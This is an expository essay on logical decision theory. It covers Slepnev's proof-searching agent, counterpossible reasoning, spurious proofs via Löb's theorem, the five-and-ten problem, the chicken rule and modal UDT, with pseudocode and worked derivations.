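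This works well for someone who expects to be copied, because there is still only one person to convince and the agreement benefits them on average. How the copies would negotiate afterwards is less clear, because in Dai's example the copy with the choice would have to give up a unit of pleasure and the other has nothing to offer in return.

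## What "could" means for a deterministic program

UDT1 and UDT1.1 both use the mathematical intuition to work out what would follow if the agent returned each output, and they compare the outputs on that basis. But a deterministic agent has only one possible output, so it is unclear what the agent compares when it chooses.

A deterministic program can return only one output, but it still has to compare its options. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Possibility and Could-ness* that nobody can write a decision procedure that skips the comparison and simply returns that output, because the output depends on how the comparison turns out.

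### Earlier answers

Yudkowsky's answer starts from a simple planning program. The program has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. It keeps a list of states marked as reachable and extends the list until it includes the goal. Someone who can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can add Berkeley to the list before setting out. The program treats its basic actions as reachable from the outset, since otherwise it would have nothing to search.

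In Yudkowsky's view, "I could do it" is how this label feels from the inside. "I could jump off that cliff" is then true of someone whose brain will certainly never choose to jump. (In "I could have a heart attack at any time", the word has another meaning and expresses a probability.)

Philosophers have a similar theory, that people are able to do whatever they would succeed in doing if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces it to David Hume and G. E. Moore and notes that philosophers have proposed many counterexamples. Both accounts explain "could" in terms of "would". Yudkowsky's planner already knows what each action would lead to, but in Newcomb's problem people disagree about this.

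The following year, Anna Salamon examined "would" in a series of LessWrong posts. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, uses Judea Pearl's method for causal graphs, which underlies the formal versions of CDT and TDT. To evaluate "If last Wednesday had been sunny, there would have been more people on the beach", the method sets the weather to sunny, leaves the day as Wednesday, ignores the season and calculates the new number of visitors.

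For a decision, somebody has to choose which variable to set. Salamon gives three options:

- **The act**, as in CDT.
- **The agent's innards**, meaning the physical machinery between its senses and its acts. Omega has scanned this machinery, so the forecast changes with it and the agent takes one box.
- **The output of the agent's computation**, as in TDT. Unlike an agent that sets its innards, this one cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a distant agent that runs the same computation, even if neither has scanned the other.

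Pearl's method gives a definite answer once someone has drawn the graph and picked the variable, but it doesn't help with picking.

Stalnaker and Lewis developed the most popular philosophical account of "would". On this account, a conditional is true if its "then" part holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours where its "if" part holds. Lewis first took closeness to be overall similarity. Kit Fine objected that "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" would then be false, because a world where a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than one with a nuclear war. In 1979 Lewis replied by ranking the factors that make a world close to ours. Avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature comes first, then matching our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small breaches.

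Even ordinary choices raise a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) points out that standard theories of counterfactuals must then say that if you had chosen differently, either the laws would have been broken or the universe would have started out differently. Gallow proposes a theory that avoids both of these strange claims.

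A deterministic program raises a harder problem than a deterministic universe, which could at least have begun differently. No possible world contains the same program returning a different output on the same input. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. On the standard accounts, all counterpossibles are true, because there are no possible worlds where the "if" part holds and the rest fails. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" is then just as true as "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician". So every output an agent does not return would lead to every utility, which the material conditional also implies. Some philosophers accept this result and try to explain why such sentences sound false. Others add impossible worlds to the theory, and then need to decide which of them are closest.

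Most people may be able to avoid the problem. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* distinguishes two readings of "if my decision procedure recommended one box". On the first, the sentence is about whatever procedure the agent has, and it describes a possible situation because the agent might have had a different procedure. On the second, it is about the particular function the agent uses, and only then is it a counterpossible. An agent needs the second reading only if it is certain which function it uses. Kocurek thinks this is rarely true of humans but may be true of artificial agents, which might have access to their own source code, as Slepnev's agent does.

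### Slepnev's algorithm

In August 2010, Slepnev proposed an agent that needs neither a causal graph nor a measure of closeness between worlds. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes two deterministic programs. The first, agent(), returns a whole number that stands for an action. The second, world(), calls agent() and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both, so it isn't uncertain about the set-up at all. It works like this:

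```
agent():
    for every proof up to length N:
        if it proves "agent() == A implies world() == U":
            record A and U
    return the A recorded with the largest U
```

Here "implies" is the material conditional. If the search finds no theorem of this form, the agent can return a random action or zero. The agent never runs world(), which would call agent() again and recurse forever. It only checks a finite list of proofs, so it always stops.

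Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem uses 1 for taking the opaque box and 2 for taking both:

```
world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2, otherwise 0)
```

The first line puts $1,000 in the transparent box. The second is Omega's forecast, which determines what goes into the opaque box. The third pays out the contents of the opaque box and adds the $1,000 if the agent takes both.

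Suppose that agent() returns 2. The second line then leaves the opaque box empty, the third adds $1,000, and the total is $1,000. Now suppose that it returns 1. The second line puts in $1,000,000, the third adds nothing, and the total is $1,000,000. The search therefore finds two theorems:

- agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000
- agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000

The agent returns 1. Both proofs are short, and neither depends on how agent() works. They use only the fact that agent() is the same number wherever it appears in world(), so neither proof yields the $1,001,000 that a CDT agent hopes for.

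### Why it works

The second theorem is about an action that the agent does not take. This should be worrying, because a material conditional about such an action is true whatever utility it assigns. For example, "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000000000" can be proved by tracing the whole run of agent() and showing that the result is not 2. An agent that found this proof in its search would return 2 to get a billion dollars, but would receive $1,000.

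A commenter on Slepnev's post explained why this cannot happen. Assume that the formal system is consistent and that N is large enough to include the two short proofs. Let x be the action the agent returns and y the other one.

1. The agent returns the action with the largest recorded utility, so nothing it recorded for y is larger than the best it recorded for x.
2. It recorded only one utility for x. The system can prove that agent() returns x by tracing the run, so two different utilities for x would give world() two different values, and the system would be inconsistent.
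3. It also recorded only one utility for y. If it had proved two, the system could prove that returning y leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so returning y would provably lead to any utility at all, including one larger than the utility for x. The agent would have recorded that one too and returned y.
4. The only recorded utilities are therefore the two from the short proofs. The larger belongs to action 1, so x is 1.

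The third step works only if N is large enough to also fit the extra reasoning from two utilities to an arbitrary one. But the agent's choice doesn't depend on this. Suppose the agent returned 2. It had recorded $1,000,000 for action 1, so it must have recorded at least as much for action 2. The system could then prove that world() returns at least $1,000,000 and also, from the second short proof, that it returns $1,000, which is impossible if the system is consistent.

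This second argument is close to Slepnev's own. Most of the agent's theorems are about actions it doesn't take. But the theorem with the largest utility has to be correct about what happens, because the agent makes that theorem's "if" part true by acting on it. So the proof of a billion dollars must be longer than N, which makes sense because it has to trace a search through every proof up to length N.

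The result depends on both assumptions. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so with a long enough search the agent might take any action. If N were long enough to prove the theorem about action 2 but too short to prove the one about action 1, the agent would take both boxes. The agent gets the highest utility it can prove for any action within the limit, which may be less than the highest available.

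Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a version with no limit on proof length. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that Peano arithmetic proves will lead to each one, and takes the first it finds. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical agent, the outcomes are 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for being exploited. The agent finds no action that provably leads to 3, because the two players always make the same choice. It then looks for one that leads to 2, finds a proof that cooperating does, and cooperates.

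No real computer could run this version, because confirming that no proof of any length exists requires a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best choice, not as a practical method.

### What the agent cannot prove about itself

Another reader asked why the agent can't follow the same argument. After finding the two short proofs, it could apparently conclude that it will return 1, and therefore not 2. It could then prove that returning 2 leads to a billion dollars, and the method would fail.

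To conclude that it will return 1, the agent has to rule out a further proof that action 2 yields more. No such proof exists if the system is consistent, but Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. An outside observer can assume consistency and predict what the agent will do. Fortunately, the agent can't do this with its own axioms.

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky had observed that an algorithm can't determine which of the outputs it is considering it will return until it has finished. Slepnev's agent makes this observation precise. It has its complete source code and as much computing time as it needs, but it can't rule out the actions it won't take.

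One commenter proposed an axiom to tell the agent that it maximises utility. Under this axiom, the agent does not take an action if another action implies a larger utility. In Newcomb's problem, it follows that the agent does not return 2. But then "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000000000" is vacuously true, so the axiom also rules out returning 1. The agent must return 1 or 2, so the axioms contradict each other. Someone else replied that the rule for turning theorems into actions belongs in the agent's program, not among the axioms the agent reasons from. People can then use the rule to check from outside that the agent is doing well.

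### Ambient control

A simpler agent could work without proofs. It would replace every call to agent() in the world program with 1 and run the result, do the same with 2, and choose the number that gave the higher payoff. When a reader suggested this, Slepnev admitted that his own agent adds little when all the calls are easy to find.

They may not be, as in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem with a separate but equivalent prediction program, here called agent2():

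```
world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2, otherwise 0)
```

The simpler agent replaces only the visible call to agent(). Whatever agent2() returns, replacing agent() with 2 gives $1,000 more than replacing it with 1, so the simpler agent takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. Slepnev's agent can do better if it finds a proof that agent2() and agent() return the same number. Supposing that agent() returns 1 then also determines the forecast, and the agent can again prove a theorem for each action. Without that proof, it doesn't necessarily take both boxes. Each action leaves two possible totals, depending on the forecast, so the agent may not find a theorem for either action and may have to use its default.

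Suppose the program that carries out the choice is also written differently from the code the agent knows as its own. The world program then no longer contains the agent's code anywhere, but the agent can decide exactly as before if it can prove that both programs always return the same output as it does. *Controlling Constant Programs* calls this ambient control, because the agent controls its environment "not from any given location, but potentially from anywhere", and so has to find out where it has an influence.

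Nesov points out that the agent usually can't work out in advance whether "agent() == 1" is true, but it can make that statement true, and then everything it has proved to follow from the statement is true as well. Nesov calls a pair of theorems like the two in Newcomb's problem a "moral argument" for the better action. One theorem gives the value that the world program actually returns, and the other is true only because its "if" part is false. The agent can't prove which is which.

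On this view, the problem statement only has to include a program that computes the utility of the actual world. It doesn't have to describe alternative worlds or assign utilities to them, because the agent's proofs produce the alternatives as a by-product.

How someone writes that program therefore affects the agent's decision. A commenter noted that two programs can compute the same result but differ in what an agent with limited resources can prove about them. Nesov agreed that the decision depends on how the program defines its result, not on what the result is. In an extreme case, a program that just returns 1,000,000 has the same output as Newcomb's problem with a one-boxing agent, but it gives the agent nothing to decide because both actions provably lead to $1,000,000.

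### What the account leaves out

Slepnev claimed only to have explained an agent's counterfactuals about itself, and warned that an agent using the method on another agent would "fail miserably". Soares and Fallenstein give a simple example. An agent has three actions, High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and its program always returns Low. Someone uses their procedure to find what the agent's best action would have been. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the agent does not return Med, so it also proves that if the agent returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it picks Med.

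This can't happen when the procedure evaluates itself. If Peano arithmetic proved that the procedure does not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then have to take either that action, which would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. An agent that always returns Low lacks this protection because its output doesn't depend on proofs about itself.

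The account also differs from everyday talk about what a person could do. A commenter argued that physical laws already support ordinary counterfactuals. If someone had doubled the temperature of a gas in a sealed container, for example, the pressure would have doubled. Benja Fallenstein had once hoped to treat decisions the same way, by taking the state of the world at the moment of choice, replacing the person with a version who has decided on X, and applying the laws of physics. But if the person is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, this changes only one player's choice, so defecting always looks better. Fallenstein therefore wanted an account of what would happen if a computation returned a different result.

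A causal decision theorist would keep the physical account and defect. The commenter wanted to keep it too, but as one of two kinds of counterfactual, because people know a lot about the effects of their actions that they could never prove. Slepnev's agent is limited because it can't act on a well-supported belief without a proof.

Fallenstein also worried about how to measure success. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the best route doesn't depend on how one searches for it, so one can judge a quick method by how close it gets. In Slepnev's account, what "would" happen depends on what the agent's search finds, so it is harder to define a best answer for quick methods to approximate. Slepnev suggested running the same world program with different agents and comparing the results. That works if the world program responds only to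 what the agent returns. But a world program that examines the agent's code or measures how long the agent takes to decide can penalise any particular design, so no agent does well in every world.

Even when the agent chooses correctly, its theorem about the other action may not describe what that action would have led to. If the search finds that action 1 implies a utility of 5 and action 2 implies 1,000, the argument above guarantees that the agent returns 2 and gets 1,000. Fallenstein noted that the argument doesn't show the agent would have got 5 by returning 1. In Slepnev's account, saying that it would have got 5 means only that the search found a theorem linking action 1 to that utility. Fallenstein did not expect this limitation to cause bad decisions as long as the necessary proofs were short enough, although the five-and-ten problem shows that it can lead some proof-based agents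 to choose badly.

### A truthful function that misleads

The difference between describing an untaken action and merely proving something about it matters if the agent uses probabilities. Suppose that instead of searching for proofs, the agent calls a function that gives a probability to each statement of the form "agent() == A implies world() == U", then picks the action with the highest expected utility. This function is close to Dai's mathematical intuition. One might try to test it by checking how much probability it gives to false statements.

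Fallenstein showed that this test is not good enough. Take a world program that returns 1,000 if agent() returns 1, and 5 otherwise. A bad function might give these probabilities:

| Statement | Probability | True when the agent returns 2? |
|---|---|---|
| agent() == 1 implies world() == 1 | 99% | Yes, because agent() is not 1 |
| agent() == 2 implies world() == 5 | 99% | Yes, because world() is 5 |

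If the remaining 1% also goes to small utilities, the agent expects about 1 from the first action and about 5 from the second. It returns 2 and gets 5, although it could have had 1,000. Both of the statements that the function rated as almost certain are true. (The remaining 1% does matter here. If all of it went to 1,000 for the first action, that action would be worth about 11 and the agent would take it. But a function that gave both statements 100% would pass the test just as well.)

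The function passes the test because its output leads the agent not to take action 1. If the agent had returned 1, the first statement would have been false and the function would have failed. Since the agent doesn't return 1, every statement about what action 1 implies is true, so the test can't distinguish a sensible estimate from an absurd one.

Slepnev's agent handles this world correctly. It can prove from the text of the world program that action 1 implies 1,000. To return 2, it would need a proof that action 2 implies at least as much. If it did return 2, the result would be 5, so a consistent system couldn't have proved that. If the implications only had to be true, the agent could attach any utility to an action it doesn't take. Requiring a proof limits those utilities, because the agent has to find the proof before its choice is settled. Slepnev concluded that "the truth vs provability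 distinction is actually the heart of decision theory".

This requirement is hard to relax. A commenter suggested letting the agent make unproved assumptions by searching for theorems of the form "if X is true and agent() returns A, the utility is U" and giving less weight to those with a longer X. Slepnev pointed out that X could be the word "false", which is very short and implies any utility.

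An agent that used conditional probabilities instead of proofs would run into the same division by zero as EDT. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help, but they did not have a satisfactory one.

Proofs can also mislead the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the proof that action 2 leads to a billion dollars is valid, and the agent avoids it only because the proof is too long for its search to find.

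## Spurious proofs and the rule that blocks them

A spurious proof is a valid proof of "if the agent does a, the utility is u" that is no guide to what action a would lead to. Either the statement is true only because the agent does not do a, or finding the proof leads the agent to make the statement true. In Newcomb's problem, the proof that an action yields a billion dollars is spurious, but it is too long for the agent to find.

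Other spurious proofs are much shorter. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, from March 2012, credits Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger. These proofs rely on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let □φ stand for the sentence "Peano arithmetic proves φ", which Peano arithmetic (PA from here on) can itself express. The notation PA ⊢ φ means that PA does prove φ. Löb's theorem is then

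If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ

If PA proves □φ → φ, meaning that φ is true if PA can prove it, then PA proves φ. So PA proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it can prove, even though asserting it for every φ only amounts to saying that PA's theorems are true.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA does not prove φ, because a proof of φ would imply φ and contradict the new axiom. Any contradiction derived from the new axiom would give a proof of φ in PA, so the enlarged system also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. "φ is false" therefore contradicts PA, which means that PA proves φ.

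For an agent that acts on proofs, φ can be a sentence about the agent's own action. Suppose that a proof of "the agent takes action a" would lead the agent to take a, and that PA can prove this from the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent takes a, however bad a is. (The same reasoning has a benign use, since it lets some programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

### The five-and-ten problem

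*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes how a proof-searching agent that can take $5 or $10 may wrongly take the $5. The agent looks for theorems of the form "if I take action *a*, the utility is *u*". Once it has one for each action, it takes the action with the larger utility. Both correct theorems have short proofs directly from the world program, but the agent will take the $5 if it first finds a proof that taking the $10 leads to a utility of 0.

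In the derivation below, A is the agent's action, U is the utility, and a5 and a10 are the two actions. A star marks a step where PA has to prove that the agent finds a certain proof, not merely that the proof exists.

1. PA ⊢ A = a5 → U = 5. This follows from the text of the world program.
2. PA ⊢ □(A = a5 → U = 5). PA can verify the proof in step 1.
3. ★ PA ⊢ the agent finds the proof that A = a5 → U = 5.
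4. PA ⊢ □(A = a5) → □(A ≠ a10). The agent takes only one action, so a proof that it takes $5 leads to a proof that it does not take $10.
5. PA ⊢ □(A = a5) → □(A = a10 → U = 0). A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the proof in step 4 extends to this one.
6. ★ PA ⊢ □(A = a5) → the agent finds the proof that A = a10 → U = 0.
7. PA ⊢ □(A = a5) → A = a5. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes $5.
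8. PA ⊢ A = a5, by Löb's theorem.

PA is sound, so the agent does take the $5. PA's theorem about the $10 is also true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

The starred steps can't be available to every agent, because the same derivation with the actions swapped would then prove that the agent takes $10, and PA would be inconsistent. Step 6 requires PA to prove that if there is a proof that taking $10 leads to 0, the agent finds it before any proof that taking $10 leads to something else. The derivation is therefore a problem only for agents that know the order in which they search, since other agents can't complete it.

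### A proof made to order

Nesov and another reader asked for a precise example of a spurious proof at work, and Slepnev's post of March 2012 provides one. This agent receives a proof P from outside and checks it. In outline, the programs are

```
world():
    if agent(Q()) == 1: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
        agent(Q()) == a implies world() == u, and
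        agent(Q()) != a implies world() <= u:
            return a
    otherwise: decide by some other method
```

The agent looks cautious. It acts on a proof only if the proof also shows that nothing else would pay more. Q is the program that supplies the proof. (A simpler version would hand P to the agent directly, but P would then have to include statements about agent(P), and no proof is long enough to contain itself and more besides.)

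Let X be the sentence "agent(Q()) == 1 implies world() == 5, and agent(Q()) != 1 implies world() <= 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof. Quining allows X and Q to refer to each other.

Suppose X is provable. Q will find the proof, the agent will accept it and return 1, and the world program will return 5. The first half of X is then true because both of its parts are true. The second half is true because its "if" part is false. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

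Fallenstein's misleading probability function showed that an agent can go wrong even if everything it believes about its actions is true. Here the agent also has a valid proof. A designer therefore can't make Dai's mathematical intuition safe just by ensuring that it only returns valid arguments, because it also matters which valid arguments it returns.

Q is malicious, but Slepnev points out that the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it returns 10. A direct proof that the other action is better has to include the calculation, while the spurious proof can leave out that branch and is about as short as before. If the agent starts with actions that are likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious one first. If the long calculation returns 0 instead of 10, a spurious proof may even lead the agent to the right action.

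### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev and Nesov had already found a repair. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, from December 2011, the agent and the world program can both consult a halting oracle. The agent uses it only to find out whether a formal system S, such as PA, proves a given sentence. This works because a program that searches for a proof and stops when it finds one will halt only if the proof exists. The agent then follows three steps:

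1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a at once.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves "A = a implies U = u". If there is no such theorem for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Slepnev describes as playing chicken with the universe. Nesov worked it out in April 2011 as an instruction to immediately perform any action that implies an absurdity. In December, Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much neater result there.

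Two lemmas show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where action 1 is taking one box and action 2 is taking both.

**Lemma 1.** S proves that action 1 leads to $1,000,000 and that action 2 leads to $1,000. Both proofs use only the text of the world program, as they did for the 2010 agent.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose, for example, that it also proved that action 1 leads to $42. S would then prove that the agent does not take action 1, because the world program can't return both $42 and $1,000,000. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take action 1, so S would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible because S is sound.

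The agent therefore finds only the two correct theorems, and it takes one box. If S is sound, the rule is never triggered. Including it in the code still blocks spurious proofs, because if S proved that the agent avoids an action, the agent would take that action and S would have proved something false.

The same rule would stop Q. From X and the text of the world program, S can prove that the agent returns 1, and so that it does not return 2. An agent with the chicken rule would then return 2, which makes X false. A proof of X no longer makes X true, so Löb's theorem cannot be used to prove X.

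S can't predict the agent because it can't trace the oracle's answers as it could trace an ordinary program. S can't even prove Lemma 2, which depends on the assumption that S is sound.

Slepnev valued this model because it gives a definite meaning to "optimal". The 2010 agent needed a limit on proof length, which the programmer had to choose because the world program didn't determine it. The new agent returns whatever action is provably optimal in S, if there is one, so optimality is relative to S. If S is too weak to prove a theorem for some action, the model gives no answer, and Slepnev was reluctant to call any algorithm optimal in such a world.

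The model also bears on what the agent "could" do. If S never proves that the agent avoids a, then adding "the agent takes a" to S causes no contradiction. Each available action therefore has a consistent theory of its consequences, even though the agent takes only one action. Nesov at first thought this might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, but soon found it less interesting. One could get the same theories by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't analyse. But this requires first finding every place where the world depends on the agent, which is the hard part.

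### Why the 2010 agent is safe without the rule

Slepnev's 2010 agent has no separate chicken rule, but its instruction to choose the action with the largest utility found has the same effect. As *What a reduction of “could” could look like* explains, a contradiction about some action would let the agent prove an arbitrarily high utility for it, so the agent would take it. A proof that the agent avoids an action would therefore make the agent take that action.

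The agent in the five-and-ten problem lacks this protection because it stops looking for theorems about an action once it has found one. After proving that taking $10 leads to 0, it doesn't look for a proof that taking $10 leads to a billion.

The 2010 agent is protected only if its proof limit is high enough to include the extra proofs. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (March 2012) adapts the chicken rule for a program that has neither an oracle nor a fixed limit. The agent searches until it has a theorem for every action, and notes the length L of the longest proof it used. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that it does not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the best action from the original search.

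Suppose this agent faced the five-and-ten problem and found a spurious proof that taking $10 leads to 0. That proof is probably longer than the text of the world program, since it has to state a theorem about the program. A search up to 10^L is therefore long enough to also find the correct proof that taking $10 leads to 10. Together, the two proofs give a fairly short proof that the agent does not take $10, so the agent takes it. But a sound system cannot prove that the agent doesn't take $10 if it does, so the spurious proof does not exist.

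One reader asked why the second search has to go so much further than the first, and suggested a limit of L + 1. Slepnev thought this would probably work in practice but preferred the larger margin, which makes the agent's behaviour easier to prove. Even the larger margin is too small if the correct proof is more than exponentially longer than the spurious one. Slepnev expected that somebody could construct a world where this happens, but hadn't found one.

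### Which search orders are safe

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly when an agent that knows its own search order makes the right choice. The agent has a finite number of actions and an oracle for provability in PA. For each action in turn, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and checks whether PA proves that the action leads to that utility. It stores the first utility for which PA has such a proof, then takes the action with the largest stored utility. The agent's utility depends only on its action, and PA can prove what utility each action gives.

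For each action, the agent stores either the true utility or the first utility it tests. The search always stops at the true utility if it gets that far. If it stops earlier, at a false value, then PA proves two different utilities for the action, and so proves that the agent does not take it. PA then proves every utility for the action, including the first one on the list, so the search must have stopped there.

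Action A dominates action B if A's true utility and A's first tested value are both larger than B's first tested value. Benson-Tilsen proved that, ties aside, the agent takes the only action that dominates every better action and is not dominated by any worse one.

With two actions, the agent makes a mistake only if the worse action dominates the better one. In the five-and-ten problem, this gives

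| First value tested for $5 | First value tested for $10 | Does taking $5 dominate? | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes, because 5 is larger than 0 | $5 |
| Infinity | Infinity | No, because 5 is less than infinity | $10 |
| 1 | 3 | No, because 1 is less than 3 | $10 |

In the first row, the agent always stores 5 for taking $5, since the first value is also the true one. If PA proves that the agent does not take $10, the agent stores 0 for taking $10 and so does not take it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent does not take $10.

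In the second row, "infinity" is a value larger than any utility the world can yield. PA can prove that an action leads to infinity only if it proves that the agent does not take the action. Testing for infinity first therefore checks whether PA rules the action out, which is another form of the chicken rule. If the test succeeded for any action, the agent would take an action that PA had proved it would not take. Because PA is sound, this cannot happen, so both tests fail and the agent goes on to find the true utilities.

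The agent in the third row also chooses well, but it does so because it finds a spurious proof that taking $5 leads to 1, not because it understands both options. Its search order happens to work in this world and would fail in others.

The theorem implies that testing for infinity first is the only search order that guarantees the best action when the designer doesn't know the payoffs. (If there is a largest possible utility, the agent can test for that instead.) The argument is simplest when utilities have no upper limit. Suppose action i has the smallest first value, 20, and another action is worth 30. The other action's first value is at least 20, so it dominates i, ties aside. The agent will then never take i, even if i is worth a million.

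This result applies to a narrow class of agents that have unlimited logical ability, know how they search, and store one utility per action. For these agents, a designer can't replace the chicken rule with a cleverly chosen order of finite values.

### What the rule costs

An obvious objection to the chicken rule is that it makes the agent undermine its own self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen also finds this unappealing, but takes the corollary as some evidence that it may be unavoidable for an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The loss is limited, since S can still prove what each action leads to, and anyone who assumes that S is sound can predict what the agent will do.

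One could avoid the problem by asking, for each action, what payoff some other program would get by taking it. This gives the right answers when the payoff depends only on the action. Benson-Tilsen keeps to proofs about the agent itself because the aim is to understand agents that can use logic to recognise their own copies, and substituting another program would lose the connection between the agent and those copies.

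Readers of Slepnev's oracle post looked for a less drastic way to exclude spurious conditionals. One idea was to reject "if P then Q" whenever its shortest proof includes a proof that P is false or that Q is true. Slepnev replied that small changes to the formal system can make some proofs longer than others and bring back the problem with Löb's theorem. Any guarantee would then depend on how the agent lists its proofs.

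*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it is about to choose just before it chooses, and at no other time. Someone with access to its brain scans can then demonstrate that it will take $5. If the demonstration were a proof in S, the agent would take $10 and the demonstration would be wrong. But a brain scan would normally provide strong evidence rather than a proof, and the chicken rule only covers proofs.

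Another worry is that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule, which looks like dead code because a sound system never triggers it. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether the agent would do so, and the five-and-ten problem suggests why the question is hard. Suppose that, without the rule, the agent would search for proofs in the unlucky order that leads it to take $5. S can prove that the edited agent takes $5. But S can't prove that the unedited agent takes $10, because S would then also prove that this agent does not take $5, and the rule would make it take $5. The agent therefore has a proof of what happens if it deletes the rule, but not of what happens if it keeps it. A stronger system, with an axiom that S is sound, could prove both results.

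### The same trouble with probabilities

Fallenstein proposed a probabilistic version of UDT in which the agent conditions its beliefs on "my algorithm always follows policy π" and calculates the expected utility, instead of looking for proofs. If the agent knows too much about its own beliefs, it may be able to work out that it will not follow π. The condition then has probability zero, so calculating the expected utility requires dividing by zero, the same problem that EDT has.

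The closest equivalent of the chicken rule is to take an action immediately if it has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in a framework for logical probabilities developed by Paul Christiano and others, this rule may give the action only an infinitesimal probability.

Giving an action a very small probability may not help. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it conditions on taking the best action, it concludes that cosmic rays have damaged it and that it should pay a considerable sum to be reset. The conditional probabilities are correct, but they describe what would have caused the action rather than the consequences the agent wanted to know about.

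Adding noise on purpose has a similar problem. A commenter on the oracle model suggested assuming, for the sake of the proofs, a small probability p that the agent is replaced by a program that acts at random, so that every action has a positive probability. But suppose that in Newcomb's problem the replacement happens independently for the agent and for Omega's copy of it, and that the agent normally takes both boxes. If the agent takes one box, it must have been replaced, but the probability that Omega predicted one-boxing is still only p/2. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 × p/2, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, as it is for a CDT agent.

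The method works if the replacement always affects both copies together. Slepnev didn't think this was realistic in problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A wrong choice by modal UDT

Modal UDT formulates the theory in provability logic, which studies the laws of □. Like Soares and Fallenstein's agent with no proof limit, its agent looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome, then to the next best, and so on. If it finds none, it takes a default action. It needs no separate chicken rule, because a proof that it avoids some action would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome.

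Fallenstein found a problem in which this agent goes wrong. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it yields 0. An agent that simply takes action 1 gets 10, because PA is sound and so can't prove that the agent doesn't, but modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5.

Let C be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not". This sounds absurd, but PA proves it:

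1. Suppose that PA proves C. PA then also proves that action 1 leads to 0, because this is what the world pays in such a case.
2. Suppose too that the agent takes action 1. PA proves that action 2 leads to 5, so the search never gets as far as 0. The agent must have found a proof that action 1 leads to 10 or to 5.
3. PA has now proved two different utilities for action 1, so it proves that the agent does not take action 1.
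4. C is therefore true if it is provable. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to 0, and the agent prefers the 5. The agent takes each action's consequences from theories that PA can't refute. For action 1, those theories all include a proof that the agent avoids action 1, and in them the agent takes action 1 only because it is playing chicken. No such proof actually exists, but PA can't rule one out.

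One could reply that the problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent as well as on what the agent does. Fallenstein also proved that, for each world in which the payoff provably depends only on the action, adding some true axioms to PA lets modal UDT get the best result that any agent could. These axioms can just list the outcome of each action.

Fallenstein still found the failure troubling. When PA proves nothing about an action, the agent at least has a sign that something is wrong. Here PA proves exactly one utility for each action, which is when the agent's choice ought to be reliable.

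### Proof length as a guide

Correct theorems about an action often have short proofs that use only the world program, while misleading ones may require a long trace of the agent's run. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if P then Q" is much shorter than any proof of "if P then not Q", then Q is what would really follow from P. He proposed this as a sufficient condition for a sensible counterfactual, not as a definition. The conjecture was deliberately informal, since nobody had an exact definition of what would "really" follow.

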